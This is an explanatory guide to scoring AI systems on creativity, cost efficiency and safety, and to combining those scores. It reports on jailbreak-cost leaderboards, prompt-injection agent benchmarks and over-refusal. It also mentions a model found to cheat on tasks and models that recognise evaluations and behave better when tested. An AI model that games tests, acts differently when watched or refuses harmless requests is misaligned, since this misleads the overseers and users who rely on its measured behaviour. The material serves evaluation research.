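A creativity entry should name the task, report quality and variety separately, and say who judged the answers. To measure quality, people who would use the results can grade answers to real requests without knowing which system wrote them. To measure variety, the tester can enter each request ten times, each in a new conversation, and count the different ideas. A group of people should answer some of the same requests, because a count of three is hard to interpret without knowing whether ten people would have produced four ideas or nine.

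Separate figures for quality and diversity also show when a gain in one comes with a loss in the other. *PRISM* (2026), which introduces a method for making models' answers more varied, reports both for stories. On one family of models, a rival method's stories scored up to 1.3 points higher for diversity but 1.6 to 6.4 points lower for quality.

For a system that names shops, the builder could replace "Creativity 87%" with "Three bakers judged 41 of 50 suggested names usable. Ten identical requests produced three different names on average, while ten people produced eight." A baker who needs one name can ignore the second sentence, but a branding agency with 100 bakeries as clients should probably choose another system, because this one often repeats names.

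## Scoring efficiency

The company's card gives its system 89% for efficiency but doesn't name a resource. Efficiency is output per unit of a resource, so a builder has to choose both before calculating a score. The most useful output to count is correct, finished work. The resource can be any of these:

- money, usually the provider's charges
- time
- tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes
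- energy
- human review, the minutes that people spend checking and correcting results

A system's efficiency can depend on which resource is measured. Brooks Review's *LLM vIPD* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, estimates that DeepSeek V4 Flash writes about 78,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5 about 32,000. But DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50, so the output for one task costs about 2 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $1.61 with Fable 5.

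Even "time" can mean either the delay before an answer begins or the time needed to complete a task. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed Tiny Aya Global as the quickest to begin its answer, at 0.2 seconds, and GPT-6 Luna at low effort as the quickest to complete a task, at 0.6 minutes. Someone chatting with a system will notice the delay, while a firm processing thousands of documents cares about completion time.

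### Cost per success

A price per attempt ignores failures. If a user repeats a task until it succeeds and pays for every attempt, then on average

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Failures can also cost money in themselves, because someone has to notice them and undo any damage. For each success, a system fails on average (1 − success rate) ÷ success rate times. Multiplying this number by the cost of a failure gives the amount to add per success. The table shows this calculation for three invented systems.

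| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | With $10 per failure | With $30 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | $2.40 | 62% | $3.87 | $10.00 | $22.26 |
| System B | $0.60 | 48% | $1.25 | $12.08 | $33.75 |
| System C | $0.30 | 56% | $0.54 | $8.39 | $24.11 |

If failures cost nothing, C is the cheapest and A is by far the most expensive. A becomes cheaper than B once a failure costs more than $5.57, and cheaper than C once it costs more than $19.30, which is about 19 minutes of work for an employee who costs $60 an hour. B is never the best choice, because C is both cheaper and more reliable.

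The turning point also depends on what the firm does after a failure. If an employee takes over the task instead of running the system again, A is cheaper than C only when the employee's work costs more than $35 per task.

The news site VentureBeat ran a small test of this kind with real models. It planted five kinds of fault in a program of about 8,400 lines and gave each model three attempts at each. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports these results:

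| Model | Successes in 15 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

The low price of DeepSeek's model doesn't include the cost of its 11 failures. If each failure cost between about $1.40 and $34, Opus 5.5 would be the cheapest of the four models. Above $34, Fable 5.2 would be the cheapest, but only because it succeeded one more time than Opus 5.5 in 15 attempts, which isn't enough to show that it is the better model.

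The average also hides differences between tasks. All four models fixed the simplest fault every time, so the cheapest model is the obvious choice for such work. None ever fixed the hardest fault, in which two errors masked each other, and more retries might not have helped, whether at $0.25 or $8.90.

### How Artificial Analysis measures cost

One of the two main cost figures that Artificial Analysis publishes for each model is the blended price, which is the average price per million tokens if 70% are cache hits, 20% are other input and 10% are output. Cache hits are input that the provider has stored from an earlier request and charges less to read again. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a discount of about 98% on cache hits, so its blended price is about $5.70. At the same prices, three parts input to one part output with no cache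 hits would average $16 per million tokens.

The second figure, cost per task, takes into account how many tokens a model uses:

1. For each benchmark in the Intelligence Index, multiply the number of tokens of each type by their price.
2. Divide the total by the number of tasks in the benchmark.
3. Average the results, using each benchmark's weight in the index.

If a coding benchmark with 60% of the weight costs $10 per task and a quiz with 40% costs $0.50, the weighted average cost per task is 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $6.20. A buyer who only needs quiz-like answers would pay much less.

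The result can change without a new test because Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache. Time per task is also calculated, by dividing output tokens by the speed at which the provider delivers them, so it excludes any wait for tools, such as a program's own tests.

Cost and speed have no weight in the index itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave no reason for this when it introduced the per-task measures in June, but one good reason is that providers can change their prices overnight. If cost counted towards the index, a price cut would raise a model's intelligence score even though the model answered no more questions correctly.

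### Effort settings and the cost-performance frontier

A model's cost depends heavily on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these figures in October with version 5 of its index:

| System | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | $10.04 |

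Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both score about 35 at low effort. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 gains 23 points but costs ten times as much. Sol gains 20 points at maximum effort, where it costs only 29 cents more per task than Opus 5.5 at low effort. An efficiency score for Opus 5.5 therefore means little without the effort setting.

Plotting score against cost shows which models are worth considering. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "dominated" if another scores at least as high, costs no more and is better on at least one of the two. The models that are not dominated form the cost-performance frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

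None of the four systems in the table dominates another. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort is off the frontier because it cost $13.04 per task and scored no higher than Opus 5.5, which led the index.

Opus 5.5 scores at least as high as Fable 5.1 and costs less, so a buyer can rule out Fable 5.1 without choosing an exchange rate between dollars and points. If a buyer values each point at *v* dollars per task, a system is worth *v* × score − cost, which is higher for Opus 5.5 at every positive *v*.

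The buyer needs an exchange rate between points and dollars only to choose among the systems on the frontier. Moving from Sol to Astra costs $4.97 more per task and adds two points, or about $2.50 a point. Moving from Astra to Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs another $3.80 per task and adds one point. Because the scores are rounded, the actual gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

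Dividing score by cost implicitly treats twice the score as worth exactly twice the money. A useless system that scored 1 and cost a hundredth of a cent would get 10,000 points per dollar, compared with 43 for Sol.

The frontier can include impractical systems, since the top scorer is always on it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives this newer model the highest score, 65, on a slightly revised version of the index. The model was also the most expensive of the 73 ranked on cost, at $26.54 per task, and took 44 minutes per task, against a median of about 13 for comparable models. A buyer can exclude such a system by setting a limit on cost or time.

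### Prices per token and prices per task

Fable 5.2 is also an example of how token prices can mislead. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Yet its cost per task at maximum effort was about double, $26.54 against $13.04. If the mix of token types stayed the same, Fable 5.2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task.

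The choice of cost measure can also reverse a ranking. Brooks Review found that GLM-5.2 offered 24 index points per dollar based on token price, compared with 16 for Inkling. Based on the cost of the output for a finished task, Inkling offered 350 points per dollar and GLM-5.2 offered 270, because Inkling generated 25,000 tokens per task and GLM-5.2 generated 43,000.

Long-term price trends also depend on the measure. Gundlach and colleagues combined token counts from three benchmarks with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold per year. The estimate is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, where it is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price.

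Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The two findings are compatible. If the price of inference (running a model) falls to a tenth but a new record needs 100 times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much. A buyer satisfied with last year's performance therefore saves money, even though always using the best model costs more.

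Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices for models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for the rising ability of the models on the market, Zhu estimated a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. This is much slower than the fall Gundlach and colleagues found, but their estimate follows the best deals, while Zhu's covers the whole market.

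Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell. Two versions of the estimate rose and one fell, but all three were consistent with no change. This doesn't show that tasks stopped getting cheaper, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Zhu also reports Emberson and Roodman's (2026) estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but these data can't test it.

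### Energy

Prices are a poor guide to energy use because they also reflect competition and hardware costs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of local AI models, which run on a user's own hardware. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with hardware held constant, energy efficiency improved by a factor of 3.1 between 2023 and 2025. That is a factor of about 1.8 a year, well below the fivefold to tenfold annual fall in prices. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different models and periods.

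Someone who runs a model on their own machines can meter the electricity and divide it by the number of successes. If 100 attempts use 5 kilowatt-hours and 50 succeed, the energy per success is 0.1 kilowatt-hours. The entry should record whether the meter covered the whole machine or only its main processor. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't measure this and needs figures from the provider or an independent tester. Token counts can't replace these figures, because a large model generally uses more energy per token than a small one.

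### A reference price, a date and a workload

A builder who wants a percentage can compare the cost per success with a reference price:

efficiency = 1 − (cost per success ÷ reference price)

System C from the invented example costs $0.54 per success. It scores 89% with a reference price of $5, but would score 46% with $1 and 97% with $20. The company's card leaves out the reference price, so its 89% could describe a cheap system or an expensive one.

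The percentage also needs a date, because prices and caching change, and a description of the tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gave Fable 5.1's cost as $3.69 per index task in September. By the end of October, after Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the index's benchmarks, the figure was $13.04. Costs also differ between fields. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, GLM-5.2 cost between $0.26 and $0.58 per task across six indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance.

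It is usually better to report the cost itself than a score calculated from it. For example, a scorecard could include "280 of 500 insurance claims processed correctly, at $0.54 per correct claim, November 2026 list prices". This requires no reference price, and an insurer can add the cost of its own staff's checking time.

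## Scoring safety

The company's card gives its system 98% for safety, the highest of the five scores. "Safety" can mean at least six things, and a system that does well on one may do badly on another.

### Six meanings of safety

| Meaning | What a tester would ask |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Does the system decline to write a phishing email? |
| Truthfulness | Does it avoid false statements, even when a user pushes for one? |
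| Resistance to misuse | Do its safeguards hold against someone who is trying to get around them? |
| Conduct as an agent | Does it stay within its instructions when it acts through tools? |
| Dangerous ability | How much could it help with an attack if the safeguards failed? |
| The developer's practices | Does the company look for risks before release and report incidents afterwards? |

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted misuse very well but behaved badly as an agent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, lists it as one of two models whose safeguards held against every attack FAR.AI ran. METR, as described earlier, found that the same model cheated unusually often. Averaging the two results would hide both the model's strength and its weakness.

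Dangerous abilities are hard to fit into a scorecard because a high score is neither good nor bad in itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Security teams and criminals would both want that ability. Weak safeguards matter much more on a model like Mythos than on one that can't help with an attack, so a reader needs to see the ability and the safeguards together.

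Safety also depends on where and how a system is used. Suppose an email assistant obeys hidden instructions in one of every 1,000 incoming messages. If it can only write drafts, its owner will occasionally delete an odd one, but if it can also make payments, the same weakness could empty an account. Safeguards vary too, since a provider can filter the model's inputs and outputs, while a firm that runs the model on its own machines may leave those filters out. A scorecard should therefore list the safeguards, tools, permissions and intended users alongside the safety score.

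### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) examines how many separate qualities safety benchmarks measure. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it looks harmful), truthfulness, and health questions in which the harm depends on context.

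The researchers first used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks. They then looked for a few underlying factors that could reproduce the correlations between these abilities, using the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations badly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a good fit.

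| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), so a model's refusals are a poor guide to whether its answers are true. Contextual harm and refusal strictness were much more strongly correlated (0.65).

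The third factor is the least certain. One version of the comparison with random data supported three factors and another supported two, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between them. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for fixed phrases, so their agreement may come partly from the scoring method. The study of 56 benchmarks similarly suggested that tests can agree because they share an answer format.

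The names of the factors are only labels for groups of tests. Do-Not-Answer, for example, is a refusal benchmark that ended up under truthfulness.

The evidence against a single safety score is stronger. Models that refused more harmful requests usually also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing the harmful requests, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering the harmless ones.

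This is a pattern across 134 models, and individual models can be exceptions. In results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max scored 0.99 on HarmBench and 0.97 on XSTest, another benchmark that penalises over-refusal. OR-Bench-Hard may well be more difficult than XSTest, but a buyer doesn't have to accept a high rate of over-refusal to get a safe model.

### How an average hides over-refusal

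Two hypothetical systems illustrate the effect of averaging scores from the two kinds of test. Each receives 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 62 | 80 |
| System B | 70 | 90 | 80 |

A and B both average 80, but A helps with two harmful requests and turns away 38 legitimate users, while B helps with 30 harmful requests and turns away ten legitimate users. A school might prefer A, and a company that employs security researchers and has other protections against misuse might prefer B, but neither could make that choice from the average alone.

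The choice of benchmarks can also unintentionally determine the ranking. If the builder includes three tests of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, and each system scores the same on all three harmful-request tests, A's average rises to (3 × 98 + 62) ÷ 4 = 89 and B's falls to (3 × 70 + 90) ÷ 4 = 75. A useless system that refuses every request would also get (3 × 100 + 0) ÷ 4 = 75, level with B. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a developer could raise its model's average by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

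The same thing happens with real models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a suite of safety tests that the Future of Life Institute uses as one source of evidence. Its average puts two models almost level for quite different reasons:

| | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (resistance to jailbreaks) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
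| AnthropicRedTeam (resistance to hostile prompts) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| XSTest (harmful requests and over-refusal) | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 |

DeepSeek's model loses most of its points on stereotypes and jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and GLM loses most on XSTest. As explained in the section on reasoning, BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning more than bias, so up to a fifth of this safety average may not measure safety.

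An average can even hide a missing test. The same results give Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87 and a BBQ score of 0.00. Its five scores average 0.70, or 0.87 without BBQ. Leaving BBQ out may have been justified, since guessing on a multiple-choice test would score well above zero, so a zero suggests a technical fault. But the published average then covers four tests for Gemini and five for its rivals.

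### How capability can pass for safety

Some safety benchmarks reward a model for being capable. A question about a common misconception, for instance, is easier for a model that knows more facts. A developer could then train a larger model, watch its safety score rise and present this as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, called this practice safetywashing and proposed a way to detect it:

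1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks.
2. Calculate the first principal component of these scores and use it as each model's capability score. It accounted for 71% of the variance.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score is safer.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low.

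| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA rose with capability, as they would on a capability test. But more capable models were also more sycophantic, so averaging TruthfulQA with a score for resistance to sycophancy would have combined two scores that move in opposite directions as capability increases.

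How closely a safety score tracks accuracy can depend as much on the metric as on the property being measured. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets the better score. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

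These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations are out of date, but a scorecard builder can repeat the procedure with current models. A high correlation means that the safety column repeats information from the knowledge column. An improvement in the safety score is still worthwhile, because users benefit from truthful answers whatever their cause. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one.

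The finding about TruthfulQA also applies to the truthfulness factor of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which is based partly on that benchmark. None of their eight benchmarks was a capability test, so the factor may partly reflect capability.

More capable models are not reliably safer. *Safetywashing* showed this for sycophancy, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that reasoning models score far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

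### The audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

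The firmest result concerns R-Judge's scoring rule. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the benchmark, so a program that labels everything "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702.

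The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, but it had nearly the worst score on InjecAgent and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because that benchmark scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. If a firm later gave the same instructions to a more capable model, that model could complete the harmful task.

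How closely safety correlated with capability depended on the safety metric. R-Judge's F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge benchmark MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

Wang and colleagues could not establish that the safety scores are independent of capability. After adjusting for two knowledge benchmarks, they found no further association between the safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. They had already seen an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm disappear in a larger sample, as the correlation went from −0.64 with the first seven models to 0.02 with 18.

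AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate test of jailbreaks, at 0.72 after the same adjustment. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this supports treating AgentHarm as a measure of that one behaviour. The audit's results are a good reason not to use a single agent benchmark as the safety score. But the audit didn't measure harm in deployment or evaluate dashboards that combine several scores, so it doesn't show builders how to combine four benchmarks.

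### Three published safety ratings

The three best-known public ratings measure different things.

| | What it rates | How it produces a score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Risk Index | Models | Average of six tests, 0 to 100 | Lowest score |
| FLI AI Safety Index | Companies | Average of expert grades | Highest grade |
| AI Security Leaderboard | A model's safeguards | Estimated cost of finding a reliable jailbreak | Highest cost |

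#### The CAIS Risk Index

At its launch in late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's index averaged tests of these behaviours:

- answering biology questions that could help with both research and weapons
- giving in to jailbreaks
- being overconfident on difficult academic questions
- stating falsehoods under pressure
- deceiving and exploiting others in text-based scenarios
- taking harmful actions in text-based adventure games

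The selection avoids some of the problems described in *Safetywashing*, a paper mostly by researchers from the Center. It includes MACHIAVELLI and a calibration test, and leaves out TruthfulQA. But the total, like any average of risk tests, can hide one very bad result. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6, but that score doesn't show how it did on dangerous biology.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report refers to the Center's "Safety Index benchmarks", so the index may have changed. Anyone who quotes it should check which tests the current version contains and whether lower scores are still better.

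#### The FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety. For the Summer 2026 grades, its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the domains that suited their expertise and weighting the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. A 4.0 is an A and a 2.0 is a C.

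| Company | Overall score | HELM Safety average of its model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.87 (four tests) |
| Meta | 1.32 | not available |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Alibaba's model has the best average on the safety tests, but the company gets a D− in the AI Safety Index because most of the grade concerns matters such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure. Alibaba has no published safety framework, for example. The index is therefore a much better measure of whether a company is prepared for serious risks than of which chatbot gives safer answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

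The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. FLI acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The four companies that didn't answer its survey are among the five with the lowest scores, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators. Marking a company down for silence is reasonable, since outsiders can't check what it keeps secret, but an F doesn't prove that a company does nothing about safety. The problem may be growing. The average score on a separate index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

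Mistral, which came last, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises open-source work. It argues that customers can download its models, adapt them and build in the controls they need. The objection is partly right, because the safety of such a model does depend on the customer. One of FLI's indicators also covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is hardly possible once anyone can download it. But customers who can add safeguards can also remove them. The objection doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, and it only partly explains its model's score of 0.47 on HarmBench, the lowest of the eight models tested.

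Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. A different panel might have graded more generously, especially on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

#### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from a model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It ran the same automated attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts. An attack on a model counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI then estimated how much it would cost to find such an attack with its tools.

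Finding an attack that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for cyber alone) and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

A cost in dollars is easier to interpret than an index from 0 to 100, and a gap from $58 to $14,000 is too large to be noise. But the figures apply only to one set of tools, used by an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many working attacks. FAR.AI says that its failure to break a model doesn't certify the model as secure. The measure also leaves out over-refusal, so a system that refused everything would rank first.

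### Zero failures in 300 trials

Safety tests often end without a single failure, and it is tempting to report this as "100% safe". If a system fails at a rate of *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

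If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A system with a higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in 300 trials more than 95% of the time. For *n* trials with no failures, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
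| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the actual number may be far lower, even zero. But a company that promises fewer than one failure per million uses would need about three million trials without a failure to support the claim by testing alone. If the 98% on the card came from 100 trials with two failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, or 60,000 per million.

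These calculations hold only if the trials resemble real use, which they may not. One reason is that test sets contain a much higher share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. If 100 of every million requests to a service are harmful and the system wrongly answers 1% of those, it will produce about one such failure per million requests, rather than the 10,000 expected if every request were harmful.

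Attackers are more likely to get unsafe output than the failure rate per prompt suggests, because they choose their prompts and try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a serious hazard, the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds matters more than the success rate per prompt.

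A test that sends one message and grades one answer wouldn't detect harm that develops over weeks of conversation. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves before their suicides. FLI warns that the benchmarks it uses probably understate harms of this kind.

### The case for publishing a safety number

Safety scores are worth publishing despite these problems. When Stanford CRFM introduced HELM Safety in 2024, developers already reported capability results in a fairly standard form but had no common practice for safety. A company that chooses its own safety tests can pick the ones its model passes, and even a crude common test makes that harder. FAR.AI also found large differences between models that their makers all describe as safe.

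A public ranking may also put pressure on developers. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now answer it, after little interest at first. Tegmark isn't a neutral source, however. The rankings may have improved disclosure, but xAI stopped responding in 2026, and FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

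Pressure can also produce the wrong improvement. If a scorecard publishes only refusals of harmful requests, the cheapest way to climb is to refuse more of everything. A builder can make this less rewarding by printing the two rates next to each other. For a bank's customer-service chatbot, the safety entries could be:

- refused 297 of 300 requests for help with fraud
- answered 188 of 200 harmless questions that mention fraud
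- followed none of 1,000 instructions hidden in customers' documents, so the plausible rate extends to 0.3%
- has access to account balances but can't make payments

A bank can set a floor for each of the first three. The fourth tells it how much damage a failure could do.

Better reporting can't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list this among the reasons to distrust safety scores, since a model could change its behaviour on selected items and still get a believable total. The concern also applies to highly rated models. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model on the Risk Index at the time, had noted that the model tended to recognise when it was being evaluated.

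Suppose a system recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, but fails on 5% of all other prompts. Its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, while users experience 5%. More trials of the same kind would only measure the 1% more precisely. A bank using the system could instead have staff review a sample of real conversations, with customers' consent, and count the failures. If the failure rate is well above that of comparable test prompts, the bank should rely on the rate from the conversations.

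## Combining the five scores into one

A builder who wants one total has to choose how to normalise the scores, how to weight them and which rule to combine them with. Each of these choices can change which system ranks first, as the results of three invented systems show:

| | Reasoning | Creativity | Knowledge | Cost per task | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 62% | 1180 Elo | 54% | $2.40 | 97% |
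| System B | 48% | 1300 Elo | 50% | $0.60 | 99% |
| System C | 56% | 1240 Elo | 45% | $0.30 | 90% |

A leads on reasoning and knowledge, B on creativity and refusals, and C on cost. Cost is measured per attempt to keep the arithmetic simple, although cost per success would be a better measure.

### Normalising the scores

One common method gives the worst system on each dimension 0 and the best system 1:

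normalised score = (score − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

For cost, the worst score is the highest price, so B gets (0.60 − 2.40) ÷ (0.30 − 2.40) = 0.857.

| Worst-to-best scaling | Reasoning | Creativity | Knowledge | Cost | Refusals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.556 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.683 |
| System C | 0.571 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.414 |

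The other method uses ranges that the builder sets in advance. Here, the builder divides percentages by 100, scores creativity as (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, and scores cost as 1 − (cost ÷ $3).

| Fixed ranges | Reasoning | Creativity | Knowledge | Cost | Refusals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.534 |
| System B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.634 |
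| System C | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.636 |

C moves from last place to first with the same systems and test results, mainly because it has the lowest refusal rate and the lowest knowledge score of the three. Worst-to-best scaling turns both into 0, while the fixed ranges turn them into 0.90 and 0.45.

A serious weakness of worst-to-best scaling is that each system's scores depend on which other systems are in the table. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 55% on reasoning, 1100 Elo on creativity and 52% on knowledge, costs $2.80 and refuses 80% of harmful requests. D is worse than A on every dimension, so nobody who could choose A would choose D. But adding D widens the range on three dimensions. A's mean rises from 0.556 to 0.691 and B's only from 0.683 to 0.687, so A overtakes B.

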